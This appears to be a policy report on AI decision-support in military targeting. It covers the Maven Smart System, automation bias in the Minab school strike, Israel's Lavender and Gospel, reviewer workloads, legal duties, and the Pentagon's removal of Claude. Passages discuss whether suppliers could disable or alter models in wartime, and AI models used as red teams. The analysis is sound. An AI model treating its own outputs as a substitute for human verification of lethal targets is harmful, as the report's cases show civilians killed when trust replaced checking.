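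Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered report, with a plain assessment on top and technical detail for readers who ask for it. In the exercise, only a minority of the officials asked for that detail. The researchers also suggest short expert briefings just before important decisions, which would reach people who don't know what to ask. They did not test either proposal.

Researchers also understand little about how analysts use a model's own statements of uncertainty. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes this as an open question and proposes experiments to answer it. Until there are results, a headquarters that adds a confidence score to every item is guessing how the scores affect readers.

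### The commander

A commander is further from the evidence than an analyst and often can't open the image or read the reports. Software also offers more plans than a staff does, ten instead of three in the DASH-2 experiment. A commander with half an hour to decide could spend ten minutes on each plan if there were three, but only three minutes on each if there were ten. The officers who wrote the three plans could also explain what they had considered and rejected.

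The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer plans, each different from the others in important ways, with a note on what would make each one fail. Somebody still has to choose which plans the commander sees, and that choice deserves as much scrutiny as the final decision. None of the published DASH results show whether commanders choose better from ten plans than from three.

Ranked lists also affect commanders through anchoring, the tendency to judge later information against whatever one saw first. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an AI-based report predicting an imminent attack, which may leave decision-makers alarmed even after human analysts conclude that the risk is lower. With a ranked list, a commander may spend the meeting discussing whether to overrule the top option and never ask whether a good option is missing.

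The commander, or a deputy, could write down a first choice before opening the software's list. This would take a few minutes and leave a record of how often the software changed someone's mind. There is little evidence on how well this works. All the participants in the West Point experiment answered before receiving advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the advice first.

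Staff may also find it harder to explain figures that software produced. Suppose the estimated chance of an enemy attack within 48 hours rises overnight from 40 to 65 percent, and the commander asks why. An analyst who had made both estimates would know the reason, such as a patrol's report of fuel trucks moving forward. If software made them, the cause could be that report, but it could also be a new version of the model or a data feed that had started working again. ODNI already requires analysts to explain changes in their major judgements. A headquarters could apply the same rule to its briefings and leave out any figure that the briefer can't explain. This would slow down the briefing and exclude some useful figures.

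Loss of skill would be the slowest problem to appear. A lieutenant who spends a year compiling reports by hand learns which units exaggerate, which sensors fail in the rain and what a normal day looks like. If software takes over this tedious work, the lieutenant may not learn these things. The damage would show up 15 or 20 years later, when that lieutenant commands a battalion and the network goes down.

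An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, argues that a commander's intuition comes from studying theory, repeated practice and learning from successes and failures in the field, and that relying on an AI adviser weakens these sources. It calls this "cognitive debt". Its example is a hypothetical adviser that accompanies one commander for years. The essay presents the loss of practice as almost certain but offers no data. The argument is plausible, especially for junior staff, but nobody has yet measured the effect in a headquarters.

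Armies can try to preserve people's skills by having them do some of the work unaided. Unaided searches give analysts practice and also measure what a detector misses, so they are useful even if the fear of losing skills proves exaggerated. Exercises with the system switched off would give commanders and their staffs practice too. To find out whether this practice is enough, an army could test the same officers without the software every year and see whether their scores fall.

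The essay's most convincing example is about trust between a battlegroup commander and the battlegroup's intelligence officer, who may be a young captain the commander has known for a few weeks. If the captain disagrees with an AI adviser that the commander has used for years, the commander will probably side with the AI. The captain will notice and may keep quiet next time.

Deliberate disagreement is meant to prevent this. A "red team" argues the enemy's side or looks for flaws in the plan. The Cove essay suggests the AI adviser could play this role constantly, and some of the British officials in the Hughes study wanted one AI model to challenge another. The British trial of planning assistants offers slight support for this approach, but it involved only two planners.

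An AI red team that uses the same data as the AI planner will repeat any error in that data. It can also produce endless objections, and a commander who receives 20 a day will soon stop reading them. A person with access to other sources is better able to find a mistake that the models share. That person could be a young captain, if the commander asks for the captain's view before anyone in the room has seen the software's answer.

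## Who checks the output, and who is responsible for the decision?

US commanders say that a person approves every strike that MSS helps to plan. An approval step stops the workflow until an authorised person accepts the output. Whether that person also checks the strike depends on how the step works.

### What makes an approval a check

A reviewer needs enough time, access to the evidence, the authority to refuse, and confidence that they won't be punished for refusing. If any of these is missing, their signature adds little assurance that the output was properly checked.

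The time needed to check an output varies a great deal. A reviewer may need only a minute to confirm that a fresh image shows a missile launcher, but finding out who uses a building can take days of watching it. Reviewers also need to be free when the requests arrive, so a lawyer who gets 30 requests at noon may not have enough time for each, even if the night before was quiet.

Access to the evidence means seeing the original images and reports, their dates, and anything that casts doubt on the target. An officer who sees only a name, a coordinate and a green tick can confirm that the form is complete but not that the target is real. Extra time doesn't fix this, because studying a ten-year-old image for an hour won't show what is there now.

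Authority to refuse means the attack doesn't go ahead if the reviewer rejects it or doesn't answer. If an order goes ahead unless somebody objects within five minutes, a reviewer who misses the deadline because of a phone call has in effect approved it.

Penalties are the hardest to see because no rule mentions them. In the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen recalls that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged in 2025 that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, contradicting President Trump's claim that they had. The assessment angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. The assessment may not have been the reason, but an analyst with unwelcome doubts about a target could easily conclude that it was.

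A headquarters can test whether its final reviewers are checking the targets they approve. Suppose staff propose 300 targets a day and 2 percent are wrong, or 42 a week. If the reviewers reject no targets that week, either earlier staff caught every mistake or the reviewers aren't checking. To find out which, testers could add a few deliberately wrong targets to the list, block any real order from going out, and count how many the reviewers reject.

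### The duties of people who plan attacks

The law of armed conflict places duties on people who plan or decide on attacks, whatever software they use. The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain and most other NATO members have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. The US still accepts the core duties as binding custom but disputes some of the treaty's wording.

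Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A school normally meets neither condition, and the treaty requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian when in doubt.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building at noon, but the law provides no formula for weighing their lives against the military value of destroying a radar station, so a person has to make that judgement.

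The duty to take precautions matters most for decision-support systems. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so better software may raise the standard. If a program can compare a target's record with this month's satellite image in seconds, a headquarters that has the program will find it hard to argue that it had no time to check the target.

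Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, not on what came out later. This protects a commander who honestly relied on false intelligence, but offers much less protection to one who dismissed a warning that the intelligence was old.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

The best-known American rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, mostly doesn't cover decision-support systems. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A cruise missile flying to coordinates that an officer approved doesn't meet that definition, even if software proposed the coordinates. The directive mentions software that cues and prioritises targets, but as a feature of semi-autonomous weapons, which it exempts from the senior review that autonomous ones need.

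Broader rules do cover systems like MSS in general terms. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for all its AI to be traceable and governable, among other things. Britain opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", and a separate 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets requirements for AI across its defence ministry. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use also cover all AI, though each member applies its own weapons rules. A 2023 political declaration that the US and Britain support explicitly includes decision-support systems but isn't legally binding.

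None of these documents sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or lists the evidence a reviewer must see. An armed force can therefore comply with its policy on autonomous weapons even if its officers barely review targets before approving them.

Suppliers' contracts could also set limits, but they have the same gap. CSIS reports that Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon demanded wording that allowed "any lawful use". Even Anthropic's terms would not have prevented a headquarters from using Claude to help prepare a target list for people to approve.

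### 342 targets a day

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, stated the commanders' position on X on 11 March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). CSIS argues that MSS can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous, because analysts still validate the labels that models produce. Critics say that human approval becomes a formality as the number of targets rises, and cite cases such as that of a targeter who got used to clicking "accept".

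By CENTCOM's count, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. The table shows how long each target's review could last if one person reviewed each target and every reviewer worked 12 hours without a break.

| Number of reviewers | Average day (342 targets) | Day with 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 32 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 60 | 2 hours 6 minutes | 43 minutes |

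If an analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer all had to review every target, each would have a third of the time shown. CENTCOM has not published how many people reviewed targets, so any row could be close to the truth.

Even with a known number of staff, the daily average is a poor guide to how much time reviewers had for each target. Planners had months to review many of the first day's targets. Urgent targets come in bursts, and a lawyer who gets 30 in an hour has two minutes for each, even if the rest of the day is quiet. The count also leaves out rejected targets, so if reviewers rejected half of what they saw, they handled 684 a day. But 20 aircraft shelters at one airbase may count as 20 targets and need only one check of who controls the base.

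Adding analysts doesn't give the commander more time. One commander who personally approved all 342 in a 12-hour day would have about two minutes for each. Commanders can delegate approval, but then a more junior officer makes the final decision.

Integration may also remove some unintended checks. When staff had to move a target by hand from one system to the next, each transfer took time but also gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake. In MSS, one user can go from a detection to a strike order without those transfers.

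### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems raised the same concerns before the war with Iran. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 the Israeli military publicly described it as a tool that uses AI to produce targets quickly and passes its recommendations to a human analyst. Lavender deals with people, and its role is more disputed.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the Gaza war. A manual check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

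If the 10 percent error rate held across all 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A reviewer who checks only whether someone is male would miss nearly all the mistakes, since most of the people listed were men.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met legal and military requirements. The military thus acknowledges using software to help find targets, while the claims about 20-second reviews and the error rate rest on the officers' testimony. A list that only cross-references sources could still have the effect the officers describe if reviewers treated a name's presence on it as proof.

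### The school in Minab

The best-documented mistaken strike of the Iran war hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, although satellite images and verified videos also point to a US strike.

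The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and by 2018 it had painted walls and playground markings visible from space. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s, and its AI-assisted replacement isn't fully working yet, according to tportal's *Otkrivena pozadina jednog od najkrvavijih američkih napada u Iranu*, a Croatian summary of CNN's reporting.

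The old database entry had been noticed. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings that intelligence on some targets was years out of date, and commanders set those warnings aside. A Romanian account of the same story, Antena 3's *CNN*, adds that a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could go on the list. The approving officer therefore had both a warning and the authority to refuse. Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead for the sake of speed.

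Analysts had rushed to update the records of mobile targets and those most dangerous to US forces, and left many fixed sites for later. Those priorities were sensible for protecting American troops. But strikes on fixed buildings are the easiest to postpone, so commanders could have left the unverified sites off the first day's list.

Accounts of AI's role in the strike on a school in Iran have changed. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that officials told the New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry were telling Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on the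 AI in MSS. These staff expected MSS to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. MSS had also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

These accounts are compatible. The database already labelled the school as a base, and none of the accounts describes a model making that mistake. The reported failure was that staff trusted MSS to catch an error already in its data.

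That trust is harder to reconcile with the warnings CNN described, though it is unclear from the reports whether MSS displayed them. Perhaps senior officers saw the warnings when they approved the list, while staff who later worked on the targets saw only the finished list and took the lack of a warning as a good sign. If so, when someone overrides a warning, the warning and that person's name should stay attached to the target.

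Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to MSS that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was technically possible, but it does not show that anyone had asked for one before the war.

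Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, removing people who might have asked questions. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and included mapping where civilians were and looking for less dangerous ways to strike. Officials don't know whether a review would have saved the school.

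In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, not an accidental hit near the base. The mission held that the US failure to update its data and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

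"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, the White House dismissed the council that commissioned it, and the State Department rejected its findings. Klare notes that the White House had earlier claimed that all the targets struck in Iran were legitimate.

The mission also condemned a strike the same day in the city of Lamerd, which it said killed 22 civilians. It said the missile was too imprecise to use in a populated area, whatever the intended target. CENTCOM denies striking the city, and no public finding links AI to the attack.

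### One outdated record

A simpler, invented case shows how responsibility spreads. In 2014 an intelligence agency records a warehouse as an ammunition depot. In 2021 an aid organisation begins storing food there, but nobody updates the record. Years later, a vision model finds 12 trucks at the loading bay. The platform links them to the old record and displays "active ammunition depot". An analyst confirms that the trucks are there, and a commander approves a strike.

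| Person or organisation | Part in the error | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner (the agency that keeps the record) | Left the 2014 label in place | Reviewing old entries and passing on corrections |
| Developer of the vision model | None, since the trucks were real | Making clear that the model can't tell what a truck carries |
| Tool builder | Combined new trucks with an old label and left the label's date off the screen | Showing the age of every record behind a recommendation |
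| Analyst | Checked the trucks but not the building | Checking the fact that makes the building a target |
| Commander | Approved without asking when anyone had last verified the depot | The decision, and whether staff had the means to check it |

Everyone in this chain can truthfully blame somebody else. Drinkall explains that philosophers call the result a "responsibility gap", in which people and machines share a task in ways that obscure who is responsible.

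The legal gap in responsibility is narrower than it looks. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and the people who plan and approve an attack can't transfer their duty to verify the target to a software company. Criminal guilt, however, generally requires intent, and courts and lawyers disagree about when recklessness is enough. If several people are each slightly careless, civilians can die without anyone having committed a crime. Accountability then has to come from compensation, discipline and better contracts instead of a criminal trial.

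The commander's share of the blame depends on what the screen showed. If it gave the record's date as 2014, the commander should have asked about it. If the builder left the date out, the builder and the official who accepted the tool into service deserve more of the blame. An officer who demanded 500 targets by morning also bears some responsibility, even if that officer never saw this target.

Users' beliefs about a tool may not match the contract for it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that staff often develop their own understanding of what such tools do. In the warehouse case, the analyst might assume that the platform rejects old records, while the builder assumes that the analyst checks them. The headquarters could prevent this by naming one person who must confirm the age of the evidence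 for each target and telling everyone else who that person is.

### Records for an investigator

To find out who made which mistake, an investigator of the warehouse strike would need:

- the database entry as it stood at the time, the date of its last verification, and any notes on the building in other systems;
- the versions of the models and software, the queries they ran and the results they returned;
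- what each reviewer's screen showed, which items they opened and for how long;
- every warning and refusal, with the name of anyone who overrode it and the reason;
- the order sent to the weapon, and images of the site before and after the strike.

The platform has to save the database entry as it stood at the moment of decision, because someone may well correct it the next day. A viewing time of eight seconds before approval is strong evidence that nobody checked, but a viewing time of ten minutes may only mean that the officer left the desk with the window open.

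Investigators also need access to the evidence. According to Cohen, within a week of the Minab strike the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. As of early July, no one had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources also said that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

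A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, replaced the third stage because the case needed a more thorough investigation. One of CNN's sources said the inquiry and the third stage could have run at the same time. But the general submitted the report to CENTCOM, which had carried out the strike and had kept the report since April.

US senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July to ask what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target once a doubt is reported. In mid-October, Pentagon officials were planning to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions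 to force the report's release.

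## Why is integration hard to achieve and hard to reverse?

In 2019 an analyst noticed that a building in Minab had become a school, but logged the change in a system that was not connected to the main target database. Connecting two databases requires no advance in AI, and most obstacles to integration are similarly ordinary. Someone has to release the data, approve the software, find computers to run it on and decide what happens to the older program it overlaps with. Once staff have built their work around one model, removing it is also slow, as the Pentagon found with Claude in 2026.

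### Data in local files

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing software. The parcel companies whose scheduling software they take as a model also have current data on every vehicle, warehouse and driver. US squadrons, depots and transport companies keep the equivalent data in slides, notebooks and spreadsheets of their own design. At practically every command they visited or spoke with, somebody joked about how much the military relies on Microsoft Office.

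The missing data mostly concern friendly forces. Over the past two decades the Pentagon has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units in near real time. It has made little progress with mundane details, such as where the shells are, which trucks have drivers and whether a pilot is qualified to use a particular missile.

The owners of these records worry that others will misread them, find errors in them or miss their limitations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these concerns reasonable, but want the owners to help design how the platform uses the data instead of restricting access. An officer who has kept a readiness spreadsheet for two years may know that "available" includes aircraft due for inspection tomorrow, which an outside developer wouldn't know. Some owners probably also restrict access because, if a unit's figures appear live on a general's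 dashboard, its commander can't make them look better before the monthly briefing.

The Pentagon has been telling its components to share data for 20 years. Its defence review at the start of that period called for common data standards, and the deputy secretary issued another memo on the subject in 2021. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the CDAO to enforce the department's "Data Decrees" and every component to comply with them. The services must maintain catalogues, at every classification level, of their data, its interfaces and the ways to access it. A developer could use a catalogue to find a squadron's crew records and learn how to access them, but the squadron might still not keep them up to date.

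There is little public evidence of what the order has achieved. Six months after it, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still put data access first among the problems to solve. In September Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department was working to bring readiness, supply-chain and budget information into MSS, according to Defense One. In October officials were still describing a push to make data ready for AI. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many catalogues are complete or how many new feeds have resulted from them.

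### Security approvals

Before software can run on a military network, a security official has to grant it an authority to operate, which is a formal acceptance of the risk. Stanley said in September that getting from a public call for proposals to this authority "could be 18 months". Choosing a supplier through the Pentagon's online marketplace can now take days instead of months, but Stanley described the security approvals as a bottleneck much harder to remove. His office is trying out AI tools to speed them up.

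Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Certifying a replacement for an existing system is a separate procedure. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports an estimate by Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, that it could take 12 to 18 months.

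The Pentagon moved much faster than Saunders expected when its leaders wanted a substitute for Claude. Within weeks it had begun using OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Pressure from its leaders and the use of a large existing cloud supplier probably both helped. A small company with a useful logistics tool is unlikely to have either advantage.

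Security restrictions also limit what staff can do with software that has already been approved. An anonymous official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer as in four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the government systems' lack of connections to email and other programs. This is one person's impression, and a home computer has no military data to protect. The restrictions exist because a platform that reads from hundreds of sources would give an intruder access to a great deal of data at once.

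### Scarce computers and old programs

Large language models run on specialised processors, and a classified network can use only those in facilities cleared for it. If demand doubles, a headquarters on a secret network may have to wait for somebody to buy, install and approve more machines, while a business can often rent more capacity from a commercial cloud within hours.

Demand can rise very quickly. MSS handled 20 billion tokens on one day of the Iran war, an average of about 230,000 a second, and the peak rate must have been higher. There is no good public figure for the Pentagon's classified computing capacity, so it is hard to tell how close the system came to its limit. The scarcity of processors also makes it harder to keep a second model ready as a spare, because a large model occupies them even when nobody is using it.

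Older programs are a different kind of obstacle because they work and people depend on them. The Air Force's Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS) reached its first air operations centre in 2000–2001. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list seven newer tools for the same kind of work. As far as they know, only one, KRADOS, runs on live data in real operations centres, and only in some of them. KRADOS is a cloud-based suite meant to replace TBMCS.

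A new AI planning system could feed its schedules into TBMCS, run beside it or replace it. Feeding schedules into TBMCS is the quickest option, but the new software must then use the old system's formats. If the two run side by side, staff have to keep two schedules in agreement. A replacement must do everything TBMCS does from the first day, including producing orders that allied air forces can read. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco leave the choice open, but expect institutional problems to hold back adoption more than technical ones. An established program already has a budget, and its contractor and trained users would lose something if it closed.

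When each service makes such choices alone, the resulting systems may not work together. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon lacked a common framework for connecting its command systems. Without one, it is hard to decide which of two overlapping tools to keep, or to tell whether the money spent on connecting systems is actually connecting them.

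### The dispute over Claude

By early 2026, Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Undersecretary Emil Michael told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" and that its rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Pentagon leaders replied that no company should have a veto over military operations. In a memo of 2 March, Michael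 added that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, makes a more careful version of this argument. It says that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or set conditions on it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage (AFPI).

On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon issued designations under two laws. In August a California court ruled that the first was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit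 Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

The two courts reached different verdicts, but their views on the technical question are closer. The evidence in California was that Anthropic cannot see into, change or shut down a model once it is running on a military system, and the government stopped claiming otherwise. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic could exert such influence only through new versions, each of which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving.

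### Seven months of removal

Officials disagreed about how hard the removal would be. Before the ban, a senior official predicted "an enormous pain in the ass" in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Soon afterwards, Michael said disruption would be minimal because the workflows for different models were "very similar", MeriTalk reported. In March, Stanley said that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

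The deadline moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) sets out.

| Date of order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February, Hegseth's announcement | Six months | 27 August |
| 6 March, chief information officer's memo | 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April, a nearly identical memo | 180 days | 29 September |

On 5 October, 220 days after the announcement, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Some of that time went on paperwork. The Air Force did not issue its one-page order until 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, giving them until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products. This was hard for some contractors, because a program may contain another company's software that sends queries to Claude, and the end user may not know.

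Replacing Claude in MSS would require changes to both the data users supplied and the software itself. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cites sources who said users would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the new models. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that MSS used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The Marine Corps, which was still expanding its use of MSS, had an easier time and had decided by 20 March to do without Claude there, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

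It is unclear when Claude left MSS. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in MSS. Palantir may have moved the main functions early while individual headquarters kept their own Claude-based assistants. The BBC's sources may also have been describing other systems when they referred to late September.

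### How the Pentagon compared replacements

The tests began in early March with 25 "power users", people from five regional commands who already used the Pentagon's AI tools heavily. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from MSS, according to *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. The models answered the same prompts differently, and users got better results when they adapted the prompts to each model.

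That finding affects how to run a fair test. If testers give every model the prompts that staff wrote for Claude, Claude has an advantage. Rewriting the prompts for each rival makes the test more useful, because it measures what that model could do after some work, but testers should count the hours of rewriting as part of the cost.

The official who described the tests would not release any scores. The preferences of twenty-five people can show that a model is annoying to use, but not which model makes fewer mistakes. Testing outside MSS also couldn't show whether a model worked with the platform's data and tools. Michael said in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he is hardly neutral, though newer models could well be better than the version of Claude they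 replaced.

ChatGPT and Grok now run in MSS. On 1 May the Pentagon also signed agreements with seven companies to bring AI to its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The break with Anthropic may not be total. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He also ruled out supply-chain work, but not other uses.

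### What makes a model replaceable

Palantir's platform can run different models, and a source close to the company told Scientific American that swapping them was simple. That is true of the connection between the platform and the model, but the work staff have built on top is harder to move. This work takes four main forms.

Prompts rely on assumptions that nobody wrote down. Suppose a headquarters asks for "confirmed" enemy positions, and the old model happened to count a position as confirmed only if two sources agreed. A new model might require only one. The list would then get longer, and staff might conclude that the enemy has moved more guns forward.

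Tools and the programs around them depend on the form of a model's answers. For example, a function that extracts times from reports may rely on the old model converting them to Greenwich Mean Time. If the new model leaves them in Iranian time, the map will show every report with a time that is wrong by three and a half hours, and no format check will catch the error.

If a headquarters has a fixed set of test cases, it can rerun them on the new model in an afternoon to find such problems. Otherwise, it has to wait for users to complain.

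User habits take longest to change. People learn where a model tends to go wrong and check its answers there. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the transition, when people would be watching for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users, whom colleagues ask for help, have the most to relearn.

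Staff would need to do much of this work even if the Pentagon never changed supplier, because each upgrade also replaces the model. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. Without good tests and documented prompts, a headquarters takes a risk when it installs even its existing supplier's next version. Having them also makes it fairly easy to change suppliers.

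The Pentagon protects itself by having several models, in case one supplier falls behind or falls out with the government. But a second model can quickly replace the first only if headquarters staff have already run their own prompts, tools and tests on it. Otherwise, even with a licence in place, switching in an emergency would still take weeks of work.

### Dependence on the platform

Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, but its reliance on a single platform has grown. In March, as staff began removing Claude from MSS, the department moved to make MSS a program of record. Replacing Palantir would be much harder than replacing Anthropic, because everything staff have built in MSS depends on Palantir's ontology.

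European governments also worry about this dependence. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, said in October that NATO's version of MSS had "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could turn it off, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). Germany and France have not adopted MSS for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled out giving a company's employees access to national military data. Mosley's statement that customers could operate the system without Palantir's staff partly answers that objection.

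However, a supplier can have influence without a kill switch. If Palantir stopped sending updates and security fixes, NATO's software would keep running at first, but it would get worse as the formats of its data feeds changed and new security flaws were discovered. The think tank's argument against Anthropic, that control over a critical technology is a risk whatever the supplier intends, applies at least as well to Palantir.

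### When an integrated system fails

Mosley spoke soon after Ukraine reported that its Starshield satellite terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that the failure hampered the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attacks. US officials, Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave different explanations. Whatever the cause, a decision in another country can cut off an army's connection, as can jamming or a cut cable.

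An integrated system can fail in several ways, and the most dangerous is the hardest to see.

| Failure | What the user sees | What staff can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops, but the platform works | No summaries or chat answers | The map, ordinary search and spreadsheets |
| The headquarters loses its connection | The last saved picture, slowly going out of date | Local copies and radio reports |
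| The whole platform stops | Nothing | Older systems if they still run, voice, paper maps |
| The data are corrupt or deceptive | Everything looks normal | Sources that don't depend on the bad data |

The Claude ban gave the Pentagon some unplanned experience of the first kind of failure. Some staff went back to querying large data sets by hand in Excel, according to Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns*, a rewrite of a Reuters story. They could still do the work, though one official called the change wasteful. But they had warning, they still had their data, and they had been using AI for only a year or two. Those conditions might not hold if the whole platform stopped during an attack.

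Wrong data can do more damage than an outage because people keep working with it. A faulty sensor may report the wrong position, an intruder may alter a record, or an enemy may put out decoys. An integrated platform sends the false item to every display at once, so the displays all match. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that tools generally don't yet exist to detect AI failures automatically or tell operators when an answer is more likely to be wrong.

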